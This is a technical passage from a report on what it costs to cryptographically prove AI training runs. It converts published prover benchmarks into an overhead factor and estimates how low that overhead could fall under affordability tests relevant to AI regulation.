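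Published "full costs" measure different things. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* spreads the cost of the whole computing cluster over the training period. GPUs make up only about half of the total, and the rest is other hardware and energy, which a rental price already includes. On this basis, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is the same order of magnitude as the $700 million for Grok 4. Figures that include experiments are much higher. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was about $9 billion, 13 times the reference price of a run the size of Grok 4's.

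### How many chips there are

A very large proof might need more chips than anyone can rent, whatever the budget. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. Epoch's median estimates for individual developers were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI division.

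The world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Proving a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 billion GPU-hours if k is 1,000. Colossus 2 would need a little over six months to do this, assuming the work divides perfectly among its chips. It would need 53 years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would together need four years.

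These figures somewhat overstate the computing power available for proving. An H100-equivalent measures peak speed at AI arithmetic, whereas proving depends heavily on integer arithmetic and memory. The choice of workload can also change the measured growth rate a lot. Epoch AI found that, over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

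### Three tests of affordability

"Affordable" could mean several things, and they lead to very different dates. The forecast uses three tests.

A proof passes the **cost-share test** if it costs no more than a set share of the training run's cost. For a share of 100%, k must fall to 1, and for 10%, to 0.1. This test matters to developers who would prove every run routinely and to regulators who would like to require it. A 100% share is a natural benchmark because repeating the run on a trusted computer would cost the same. A proof at that price would give the same assurance without handing over the weights or data. A 10% share is closer to what a company might accept as an ordinary compliance cost.

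The size of the run and the price of chips both cancel out, so only the relative improvement rate, a, brings this test closer. Here "training" always means the run that the proof covers, not a developer's whole research budget. The distinction matters because ten per cent of OpenAI's $9 billion research budget is $900 million, which would pay for proving a 10^26 run with k as high as 6.5.

The **fixed-run test** is met when someone can prove a run of a given size for $1 billion. That is a large sum for a regulator but about 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, k must fall to 72. Better hardware and better proof methods both help meet this target, which doesn't change over time.

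Regulators and courts would care most about this test, for instance in a dispute over how a developer trained a particular model. The developer could publish its commitments during training, keep the data and seeds, and produce the proof years later when the price has fallen. A developer that didn't publish commitments during training cannot do this, however cheap proving becomes.

The relevant training-run size may be shrinking. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, but IT之家 reports that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. A lower threshold makes each proof cheaper but covers more models. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the lower end is more likely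 for 2027. Even so, requiring a proof for every such model would multiply the total cost.

**The frontier test** is whether someone can prove the largest current training run, either for $1 billion or with 2 million H100-equivalents for a year. The chip limit is a tenth of all H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $35 billion, so the limit suits a national or international effort rather than a company's compliance budget. This test would matter to states that had agreed to limit their most advanced AI. They would also need the proof quickly, since one that arrives years after training cannot stop a dangerous model from being used.

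| Run | GPU-hours | Cost of the run | Highest k for $1 billion | Highest k for 2 million H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | 72 | 2,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | 7.2 | 250 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 350 million | $700 million | 1.4 | 50 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | $1.4 billion | 0.72 | 25 |

At 10^27 FLOP, the run alone costs more than $1 billion, so the budget version of the frontier test is stricter than the 100% cost-share test. It also becomes harder every year unless a × h exceeds g. The chip version is easier to meet if the limit stays at a tenth of a chip stock that grows by a factor s each year. It then becomes easier over time whenever a × s exceeds g. With s near 3 and g near 3.5, the chip stock grows almost as fast as the runs, so a modest fall in k each year is enough to make the test easier.

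### Why a fixed level of ability is an easier target

A treaty or law might instead cover models above a certain level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that improvements in training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 6. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1×10^25 in two years. The price of proving the smallest run that reaches that ability falls by a factor of a × h × 3 each year, while the price of proving the frontier run falls by a factor of a × h ÷ g.

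Some evidence points to faster progress. Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* derives far higher rates from benchmark scores, though a commenter on the post thinks they are too high. Reasoning training can also improve performance with little additional training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers.

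A cheaper run is also easier to hide. backslashN raises this problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If dangerous models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train them. Proving a cheaper run becomes affordable sooner, but the proof covers only the runs that developers declare.

Savings in training may not carry over fully to the proof. Mixture-of-experts models are a major source of these savings. Nesov estimates that a model with eight times as many weights as it uses for any one token needs about a third of the compute of a conventional model, and that one with 30 times as many needs a sixth. But the prover must still commit to all the weights and account for the router's choices. A method that halves the FLOP of a run could leave much of this proving work unchanged, in which case k would rise and the price of the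 proof would fall by less than half.

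## Convert published prover results into one overhead factor

Developers report prover results as seconds per training step, tokens per minute or a slowdown against some baseline. Forecasters need to convert these into the overhead factor k. The conversion takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but the baseline is the most common source of error. For one published fine-tuning proof, k ranges from about 200 to 18,000 depending on the baseline. On a consistent baseline, the fastest inference provers have a k of a little over 100. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the full training of a large language model, so forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller or simpler tasks.

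### The calculation

1. Count the model FLOP that the proof covers.
2. Divide by the proving time in seconds and by the number of devices. The result is the proved FLOP per second.
3. Take the speed at which the same device trains models efficiently, and divide it by the proved FLOP per second. The result is k.

Inference takes about two FLOP per weight per token, and full training takes about six. Fine-tuning a small add-on, called an adapter, takes about four. The main weights stay fixed and don't need gradients, but the error signal must still travel back through every layer. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of weights includes only those used for each token. These figures leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add less than a tenth for an input of 2,048 tokens.

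The count includes the model's own arithmetic but not the prover's. A prover that performs more field operations for the same training step is slower, and the extra operations don't raise the count.

The reference H100 does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. Researchers ran many published provers on the A100, Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, which peaks at 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second. At the same 40%, its useful speed is 1.25×10^14.

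A missing input can make a result unusable. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove an adapter step with 2,048 tokens, but Xia and colleagues list the hardware as two to four GPUs and the model size as not reported. If the GPUs were A100s, k would be between 70 and 270 for a model with 7 billion weights, and between 500 and 1,900 for one with 1 billion.

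### zkLLM: k near 2,000

zkLLM was the first prover designed for large language models. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, proved one forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on 2,048 tokens. This took 803 seconds on one A100. The calculation is

2 × 13×10^9 × 2,048 = 5.3×10^13 FLOP

5.3×10^13 ÷ 803 = 6.6×10^10 proved FLOP per second

1.25×10^14 ÷ 6.6×10^10 ≈ 1,900.

An A100 running efficiently would finish the same forward pass in 0.43 seconds.

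The value of k depends strongly on model size. On the same GPU, Sun and colleagues needed 73.9 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 713 seconds for one with 13 billion from the same family. The larger model has 104 times as many weights but took less than ten times as long to prove, so k fell from about 18,000 to 1,700. Doubling a layer's width quadruples the FLOP in its matrix products but only doubles the number of intermediate values per token, which heavily affects the prover's work.

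Longer inputs also reduce the overhead, because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of tokens. When Xia and colleagues doubled the input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, zkLLM's proving time for one layer rose by only 42%. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, so k might be lower for them, but no one has tested zkLLM at that size.

The 1,900 figure may also be too low. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that zkLLM proves only specific components of inference, such as softmax (the function that turns scores into proportions), whereas Sun and colleagues present it as a proof of the entire inference process. Tests of the public code support some of the criticism. Xia and colleagues found that the code doesn't tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passes after someone changes the weights. Fixing this would add work, though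 perhaps not much.

zkLLMPoT gives a similar result on the same type of GPU. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens, which gives 1.0×10^11 proved FLOP per second and a k of about 1,200. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, their times of 41 to 59 seconds put k at roughly 4,000 to 6,000. These times leave out some operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

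### Attestable and FlashProve: k near 100

Attestable, a start-up that announced its first funding in August 2026, has published a much faster result. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, on one H100. The test used a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens. If this is the speed of proving, then

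2 × 31×10^9 × 53 = 3.3×10^12 proved FLOP per second

4×10^14 ÷ 3.3×10^12 ≈ 120.

With four shorter sequences at once, the speed rises to 77 tokens per second and k falls to about 84.

Attestable's 53 tokens per second is more likely the proving speed, but it could be the speed at which the model writes its answer, because Attestable doesn't state how long a complete proof takes. To write one token, a GPU must read all the weights from memory, which is 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, enough to write 54 tokens. But one reading of the weights can serve several sequences, so writing four at once should almost quadruple the total speed, and Attestable's speed rose by only 45%.

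According to noze, the company also omits other details that affect the comparison, including the name of the proof system, the finite field, the prover's memory use and any analysis of the proof's security. The security analysis matters because a prover can save time by accepting a higher chance that a false claim passes. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning that an attacker would need around 2^100 operations to forge a proof, but outsiders can't check this. As of August, there was also no public code for repeating the test. Attestable calls the figures alpha results. It rounds the inputs of matrix products to 8-bit integers, which may be too coarse for training.

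A second system now supports a value near 100. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a reply came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed as 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick. This mixture-of-experts model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so

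2 × 17×10^9 × 110 = 3.7×10^12 proved FLOP per second

4×10^14 ÷ 3.7×10^12 ≈ 107.

Counting all 400 billion weights would have given a k below 5.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Combined with the speed of 110 tokens per second, this implies ordinary inference ran at 2.6 to 3.6×10^14 FLOP per second. That is close to the reference speed, so the published overhead appears to be measured against an efficient baseline, which is unusual in this field.

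Both systems prove inference alone. Their agreement makes Attestable's figure more credible, but it doesn't show that a training prover could match them.

### DeepProve: provers that run on ordinary processors

DeepProve proves a whole generated answer at once. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model. According to Xia and colleagues, GPT-2 has 124 million weights, the Gemma model has 270 million, and the tests ran on servers without GPUs. The two speeds convert to 7.2×10^8 and 7.7×10^8 proved FLOP per second, which agree well.

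The forecast multiplies k by the cost of a real training run, so k has to compare the cost of proving with the cost of training. If DeepProve's 24-core server rents for $1 an hour, half the price of the reference H100, it proves about 2.7×10^12 FLOP per dollar. The H100 trains at 7.2×10^17 FLOP per dollar, so k is about 270,000. Comparing DeepProve with ordinary computation on the same server, which can do perhaps 10^12 useful FLOP per second, would put k at about 1,300, but nobody trains large models on such servers because GPUs do the same work far more cheaply.

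Running a prover on a GPU doesn't by itself make k low. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve's GPU version on an A100, where proving 1,024 tokens took 1,278 seconds. That is 4.3×10^8 proved FLOP per second, so k is about 290,000. The models were also tiny, which raises k for the same reasons as with zkLLM. DeepProve's high k is therefore weak evidence of what a prover designed for GPUs could do on a large model.

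Speed comparisons can also mislead if they ignore the hardware. DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work, so failing to divide by the number of machines would make k look at least ten times too low. noze describes a system that needs 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Attestable's system appears almost 8,000 times faster, but it ran on an H100, while the other system ran on one processor core.

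### What counts as proving time

Before it can prove anything, a prover must run the model in its own number format and record the intermediate values. DeepProve times this stage separately. When Xia and colleagues repeated one of its tests on 512 tokens, they obtained 57 tokens per minute, close to the published 64. But the whole job took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens per minute. The published rate evidently leaves out the time spent recording intermediate values, which made up 67% of the total and so tripled the time per token in this test.

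One-off work can also distort short tests. Xia and colleagues measured 295 to 460 seconds of set-up for DeepProve, more than the 270 seconds it needed to prove a 64-token input. In zkLLM, committing to the weights of the 13-billion-weight model takes 986 seconds, longer than the proof itself. Leaving such work out is reasonable for inference, because a provider can spread it over many requests. In training, the prover must commit to new weights after every step, so the proving time should include those commitments.

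### When the baseline is wrong

A published slowdown is a value of k only if the proof and the ordinary computation cover the same amount of work. Two cases in Xia and colleagues' measurements illustrate this.

zkLLM reportedly takes 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of a 7-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens, 249 times as long as the ordinary computation. This implies a baseline of 0.19 seconds for the ordinary computation. But a forward pass through the whole model takes 2.9×10^13 FLOP, so one of its 32 layers takes 9×10^11, which an efficient A100 would finish in about 0.007 seconds. Measured against that time, the slowdown for one layer is about 6,700.

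The baseline probably covers all 32 layers, because running the whole model in 0.19 seconds would put the GPU at 48% of its peak, a normal speed for efficient code. The shorter test, with 1,024 tokens, also supports this. Its reported 341-fold slowdown implies a baseline of 0.099 seconds, which would put the GPU at about 47% of its peak if the baseline covers the whole model, but only 1.5% if it covers a single layer.

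The value of 6,700 is also higher than the k of about 2,700 from the original paper, in which Sun and colleagues proved all layers of a model of the same size in 620 seconds. At the 47.8 seconds per layer that Xia and colleagues measured, proving all layers would take about 1,530 seconds. Xia and colleagues used a different version of the A100 and a reworked form of the public code, either of which could explain some of the gap.

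The other case is VeriLoRA, a system for proving adapter fine-tuning that uses the same main components as zkLLM. For a step on a 7-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds of proving and a slowdown of about 11,100, which implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds. But a whole step requires about 5.7×10^13 FLOP, which would take an A100 0.18 seconds even at its full advertised peak. An efficient GPU would take about 0.014 seconds for a single layer, so the 0.023-second baseline almost certainly covers only one layer.

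Times for a larger model suggest that the 253 seconds of proving also cover one layer, though this is less clear. LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers and LLaMA-2-7B has 32, so opening the weights of every layer should take at least 25% longer for the larger model. Xia and colleagues measured an increase of only 8%, from 11.5 to 12.4 seconds. The time for opening intermediate values rose by 24%, from 54.6 to 67.7 seconds, which matches the extra width of a single layer, whereas the values in the whole model grow by 56%.

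The comparison with zkLLM also suggests that VeriLoRA's 253 seconds covers only one layer. zkLLM needed 47.8 seconds for the forward pass of one layer, so about five times as long for a forward and backward pass is plausible. If VeriLoRA had proved all 32 layers in 253 seconds, it would have needed only about 8 seconds per layer for twice the arithmetic.

However, VeriLoRA reports similar times, from 122 to 249 seconds, for whole steps on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. k is about 550 if the 253 seconds cover the whole model, and about 18,000 if they cover one layer. The scaling evidence favours the higher value, but the range is too wide to base a forecast on.

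VeriLoRA uses a third baseline. It reports 1.12 seconds for an ordinary step on the 7-billion-weight model and 253 seconds for a proof, which would put k at about 230. For the 3-billion-weight model, the times are 0.89 and 122 seconds, a ratio of 137. Both ratios are well below the paper's own description of proving as about a thousand times slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

noze found a similar discrepancy in another 2026 paper, *The Cost of Intelligence*. That paper gives 0.6 seconds to prove a small network's forward pass and 0.008 seconds to run it, and describes this as a slowdown of about 1,000. The actual ratio is 75. Whoever uses a published slowdown should first recover both times and check each against the FLOP it is supposed to cover.

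### Provers that cover full training steps

Three systems have proved the forward pass, backward pass and weight update together, but only for networks with 10 to 12 million weights.

zkDL takes less than a second to prove an update for a network with 10 million weights and a batch of 64 examples. The update takes 6 × 10^7 × 64 = 3.8×10^9 FLOP, so zkDL proves at least that many per second on a GPU. If the GPU is an A100, k is at most 33,000. This baseline is a little unfair to zkDL, because an efficient A100 would have to finish the whole step in 31 millionths of a second. No GPU comes close to full efficiency on such a small task. The forecast still needs this baseline because frontier training does keep GPUs busy.

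Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, Kaizen, proves training steps for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per batch. The multiply-by-six rule doesn't work here because the network reuses each weight at many positions in an image. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the forward pass takes about 3.1×10^8 FLOP per image. A training step takes three times that per image, or about 1.5×10^10 FLOP for the batch. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a proving time of 22 minutes per step, while Liang and colleagues put it at about 15 minutes. These times give 1.1×10^7 and 1.6×10^7 proved FLOP per second, respectively. Kaizen runs on ordinary processors, and if the server costs $1 an hour, k exceeds 10 million.

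SUMMER takes 70.1 seconds to prove each step for a recurrent network, an older design for processing sequences, with 12 million weights. Each token in the batch requires 7.2×10^7 FLOP, so it adds about 10^6 FLOP per second to the proving rate. The rate would be 5×10^8 FLOP per second for a batch of 500 tokens and 10^10 for a batch of 10,000, so we can't calculate k from the parameter count and step time without also knowing the batch size.

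| Prover | Model | Operations covered | Hardware | Time or speed | Proved FLOP per second | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million weights, batch of 64 | Full training step | GPU | Under 1 second | At least 3.8×10^9 | At most 33,000 |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, batch of 16 | Full training step, joined to earlier steps | Processor | 15 to 22 minutes | 1.1 to 1.6×10^7 | Over 10 million |
| SUMMER | 12 million weights | Full training step | Not comparable | 70.1 seconds | 10^6 for each token in the batch | Depends on the batch |
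| VeriLoRA | 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | Adapter fine-tuning step | A100 | 253 seconds | 2.3×10^11 if all layers, 7×10^9 if one | 550 or 18,000 |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | Inference | A100 | 803 seconds | 6.6×10^10 | 1,900 |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | Main operations of inference | A100 | 131 seconds | 1.0×10^11 | 1,200 |
| DeepProve | 270 million weights | Inference, without recording intermediate values | Processor | 86 tokens a minute | 7.7×10^8 | About 270,000 |
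| Attestable | 31 billion weights | Inference | H100 | 53 tokens a second | 3.3×10^12 | 120 |
| FlashProve | 17 billion weights used per token | Inference | H100 | 110 tokens a second | 3.7×10^12 | 107 |

The processor rows compare costs at $1 an hour for the server and $2 for an H100. The other rows compare speeds on the same type of GPU.

### What inference and adapter fine-tuning leave out

The lowest values of k come from inference, where the weights never change. Full training adds work in three places.

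**Changing weights.** An inference prover commits to the weights once, but a training prover must commit to new ones after each update. This adds little to k at the batch sizes used to train large language models. For the 13-billion-weight model at 4 million tokens per step, zkLLM would need about 1.6 million GPU-seconds for the forward pass alone, and the 986-second commitment would add less than 0.1%. If a step covered only 2,048 tokens, the commitment would more than double the proving time. Its share would also be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, because the prover must commit to every expert.

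Adapter fine-tuning skips the matrix products that compute the gradients of the main weights. Including them adds work for the prover but also increases the FLOP covered by the proof, so k doesn't necessarily rise. With sumcheck, k could even fall, because the prover's work could grow more slowly than the FLOP. But gradients also add intermediate values, each of which may need rounding and a lookup, and Attestable's 8-bit integers may not be precise enough for gradients.

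VeriLoRA offers limited evidence on the backward pass. For the largest model tested, the forward and backward passes each took roughly half the proving time. The two passes also take about the same number of FLOP in adapter fine-tuning, so the backward pass doesn't seem much harder to prove per FLOP. VeriLoRA can't show what the missing weight gradients would add.

**Optimiser state.** At each step, Adam updates its running averages and calculates a square root and a division for every weight. VeriLoRA proves updates in at most about 0.2 seconds per step, but only because it changes a small adapter. A full update covers billions of weights. Here too, a large batch spreads the work over many tokens. With 13 billion weights and a batch of 4 million tokens, there are about 3,250 weights per token. If the prover had to account for ten values per weight, the update would add 32,500 values per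 token. The forward pass already produces more than 3 million per token, not counting attention scores.

These calculations suggest that the changing weights and optimiser state add only a small percentage to the proof of a large conventional model. The weight gradients, and the higher precision that training may need, are more likely reasons for k to be much worse in training than in inference. A training prover must also join the proofs of all the steps and handle gradients that thousands of GPUs calculate together. No published test at scale covers these tasks.

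### Three starting values for k

The starting values have to cover both how good today's best methods are and how much performance they would lose in full training.

| Starting value | What it assumes | Price of proving a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 120 | Full training is no harder to prove per FLOP than inference with the fastest current provers | $1.7 billion |
| Middle: 2,000 | A training prover performs about as well as zkLLM does for inference | $28 billion |
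| High: 500,000 | Exact proofs of real training remain far less efficient than proofs of inference | $7 trillion |

The low value is Attestable's normalised result. FlashProve's 107 is slightly better, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about how efficiently GPUs train models, so it doesn't justify changing the value. Someone would still have to build a training prover that performs this well. The value fits an all-integer run better than an ordinary BF16 run.

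The middle value allows for full training to be about 17 times harder to prove per FLOP than inference is with the fastest current systems. It also roughly agrees with an extrapolation from zkDL, which covers training. If zkDL's k fell with model size as steeply as zkLLM's, it would drop from 33,000 to about 800 at 13 billion weights. This check is weak because it extends a trend that Sun and colleagues measured over a hundredfold range of model sizes to a range of more than a thousandfold, and because zkDL's simple network has no attention layers. VeriLoRA's two possible values lie on either side of 2,000. Averaging all the published values would be less useful because it would mix results from GPUs with those from ordinary processors, and large models with tiny ones.

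The high value, 500,000, comes from a published cost estimate for proving frontier training rather than a timed proof. It is less extreme than it looks, because DeepProve's normalised result is about 270,000 for inference and Kaizen's is over 10 million for training. Both systems prove small models with software that makes little or no effective use of GPUs, so 500,000 is a cautious value for a large run but not an upper limit. It suits a forecast for ordinary floating-point training, where the prover may have to account for every rounding operation.

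## Estimate how low the overhead could go

The overhead k will stop falling once provers do only the work that the method requires, so a forecast that extends the downward trend in k needs a floor. Counting that work gives an estimate of the floor. For a large model trained in integers, the estimate is between about 1 and 10, compared with a k of 120 for the fastest inference provers today. For exact proofs of ordinary floating-point training, the estimate is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

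### Why matrix products are cheap to prove

Multiplying two n×n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. In *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, Thaler (2013) describes a protocol in which the prover computes the product by any method and then does extra work proportional only to n².

The steps are the same as in the earlier two-by-two example. Random multipliers combine the n rows of A into a single row, which takes one multiplication per entry, or n² in total. Combining the columns of B into a single column takes another n². Sumcheck can then prove the remaining sum of n products with work proportional to n. *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* (Li, Liang and Dong) counts about six multiplications and six additions per term. When n is 16,384, the matrix product takes 4.4 trillion multiplications and the proof takes about 540 million, roughly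 8,000 times fewer.

Thaler's timings show the same pattern. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns took 2.17 seconds, and the proof added 0.03 seconds. With 2,048 rows and columns, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13 seconds. Doubling the size made the multiplication take about eight times as long and the proof about four times as long.

The comparison understates the overhead because the baseline was a simple program on an ordinary processor. AI chips speed up the matrix product far more than the proof. But suppose each multiplication in the proof takes 100 integer instructions, and the chip performs 13 times as many useful FLOP per second as integer instructions. For n = 16,384, the proof would still add only about 8% to the time.

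This saving requires the chip's result to equal the exact product in the finite field, so no sum may exceed the field's range. With 8-bit integers, even the longest sum in the forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B just fits in a 31-bit field. Sums for the weight gradients run over all the tokens in a batch, so the prover would have to split them into shorter ones.

The prover must also handle many tokens at once to save work. For a single token, a layer with m×n weights needs m×n multiplications, and the prover must process just as many weights, so there is no saving. Training batches contain millions of tokens, which makes training better suited to this method than short inference requests.

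When matrix products take this little work to prove, most of the remaining work is committing to the witness and proving the non-linear functions and rounding. Measurements by Xia and colleagues broadly support this, although the most time-consuming step varies between provers. In VeriLoRA, lookups took 27% to 39% of the proving time. In zkLLM, recomputing the witness took 44% for an input of 2,048 tokens. Expander, a general-purpose prover, spent 80% to 85% of its time on sumcheck and at most 5.5% on commitments and openings. A low k therefore requires a prover built around the matrix shortcut.

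### Counting the witness

Large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The width, d, is the number of values that represent each token between layers. A typical layer has about 12d² weights. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, or about 72d² FLOP per token per layer.

The witness grows only in proportion to d. The layer sizes that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 405B allow a rough count:

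- The forward pass produces about 21d values per token in each layer. Around 13d come from the feed-forward block, which expands each token to 3.25d values and produces four sets of that size. The rest are mainly the inputs and outputs of the attention and normalisation steps.
- The backward pass produces a gradient for nearly every value, which brings the total to 42d.
- In integer training, most of these values need rounding, and the prover must account for each remainder. This brings the total to 84d.
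- Lookups need some helper values, so 100d is a reasonable round figure.

Dividing 100d by 72d² gives about 1.4 ÷ d values per FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the result is 8.5×10^-5, or one value for every 12,000 FLOP. Wider models have fewer values per FLOP, which is why k falls as models grow.

### From values to k

The overhead factor is approximately

k ≈ values per FLOP × integer instructions per value × (useful FLOP per second ÷ integer instructions per second).

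Proving each value would plausibly take 1,000 to 10,000 instructions, a range based on rough arithmetic rather than measurement. Suppose each value passes through three sumchecks, with six multiplications in each. In a 31-bit field, one multiplication takes perhaps 5 to 10 instructions. But 31-bit random numbers would be too easy to guess, so provers join four field elements into one larger number. Multiplying two of these takes up to 16 small multiplications, or about 100 instructions. The 18 multiplications would then take about 1,800 instructions, though the early rounds of sumcheck take fewer. Encoding and hashing the value would add at least a few hundred more, so the low end of the range is optimistic.

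With 256-bit numbers, each multiplication takes about 250 instructions, because the chip must split each number into eight pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other. Eighteen multiplications take about 4,500 instructions. An elliptic-curve commitment might add 3,000 or more per value, which would bring the total close to 10,000.

**The speed ratio.** Xia and colleagues measured that an A100 can issue at most 9.66×10^12 integer instructions per second on one of its two integer pipelines and 1.91×10^13 on both. Sumcheck ran at about the single-pipeline limit. The A100's useful training speed is 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second, 13 times the single-pipeline limit.

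This ratio is probably somewhat too low for the reference H100. Going by core count and clock speed, an H100 has about 1.5 times the A100's integer capacity, but its useful training speed is 3.2 times as high. The ratio is then about 14 if the prover fills both pipelines and 28 if it fills only one. Training could also run faster in 8-bit integers than in BF16, which would raise k by shortening the run without changing how long the proof takes.

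With a ratio of 13, the result is

8.5×10^-5 × 1,000 × 13 ≈ 1.1 at the low end

8.5×10^-5 × 10,000 × 13 ≈ 11 at the high end.

If the developer re-runs each step to recover its intermediate values, that computation adds 1 to k. For the proof to use no more compute than the run, the developer would therefore have to capture most of the witness during training. Even then, nearly every assumption would have to take its most favourable value.

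This floor applies only to provers that commit to nearly every intermediate value and compute with ordinary integer instructions. A method that committed to fewer values, or used the chip's matrix units for field arithmetic, could have lower overhead.

### What raises the count

**Attention scores.** The count so far leaves out the scores that attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the average token has 4,096 earlier tokens to compare with. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B makes these comparisons separately in 128 attention heads, which gives 524,288 scores per token, or 32d. Each score needs about eight witness values: the score itself, its value after softmax, the gradients of both, and a rounding remainder for each of these four. Attention therefore adds about 256d values to the original 100d.

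GPUs compute attention scores in small blocks and discard them instead of storing them, but the prover must still account for them. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, attention adds about 4,100d values, while the FLOP count rises by only two-thirds. Models that limit attention to nearby tokens in most layers would avoid much of this increase.

**Weights and optimiser state.** As in the earlier 13-billion-weight example, large batches spread the work of proving weight updates over many tokens. At ten values per weight and 4 million tokens per step, updates to a Llama-sized layer add only about 0.5d values per token to the original 100d. They would double the witness only if the batch shrank to about 20,000 tokens. Work on fixed weights is also shared across tokens. When Xia and colleagues raised VeriLoRA's input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens for a 7-billion-weight model, the time to open the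 weights barely changed, while the time to open the intermediate values rose almost ninefold.

This also limits the benefit of simpler weights. Li and colleagues estimate on paper that proving a linear layer could take 45 times less work if all the model's weights were −1, 0 or 1. The gain for a full training run would be much smaller, because most of the work in a training proof comes from values that scale with the number of tokens.

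The small experts in mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic for each value they produce. Kimi K2 has a width of 7,168, but each of its experts computes only 2,048 hidden values per token. The method used for Llama gives about 2.8×10^-4 values per FLOP for these experts, more than three times the figure for Llama. At 4 million tokens per step, the optimiser values for all trillion weights add about 5% to Kimi K2's figure. The router also adds comparisons between expert scores, but these are few compared with the values inside the experts.

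**Compression.** Finally, the prover must combine many proofs into one, which it does by proving that it checked the earlier proofs correctly. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to turn the record of many matrix operations into one short proof, while the prover's total work still grows only with n² per operation.

The overhead of compression depends on how large the pieces are and how easy their proofs are to check. One Llama layer with 2,048 tokens has about 3.4 billion witness values. If checking its proof involves 100 million values, compression adds about 3%, and merging the results in pairs adds a similar amount. But compression would add far more overhead with some current designs. VeriLoRA's verifier takes 39.7 seconds to check a step that takes 253 seconds to prove, and proving that check could take much more compute than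 the original proof.

| Integer training case | Values per FLOP | k |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-sized layer without attention scores | 8.5×10^-5 | 1.1 to 11 |
| With attention over 2,048 tokens | 1.4×10^-4 | 1.8 to 18 |
| With attention over 8,192 tokens | 2.9×10^-4 | 3.8 to 38 |
| With attention over 131,072 tokens | 2.1×10^-3 | 28 to 280 |
| Batch of only 20,000 tokens, without attention scores | 1.7×10^-4 | 2.2 to 22 |
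| Kimi K2 experts, without attention scores | 2.8×10^-4 | 3.6 to 36 |

The k column covers the range from 1,000 to 10,000 instructions per value and leaves out re-running the step.

For integer training, 10 is a sensible floor for the overhead in the forecast. It is near the top of the basic range, but near the middle of the range that includes attention at ordinary sequence lengths. A floor of 1 is the most optimistic case. Runs that use very long sequences throughout would need a higher floor.

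### What exact floating point costs

Because rounding breaks the matrix shortcut, a bit-exact proof of floating-point training must follow the individual additions.

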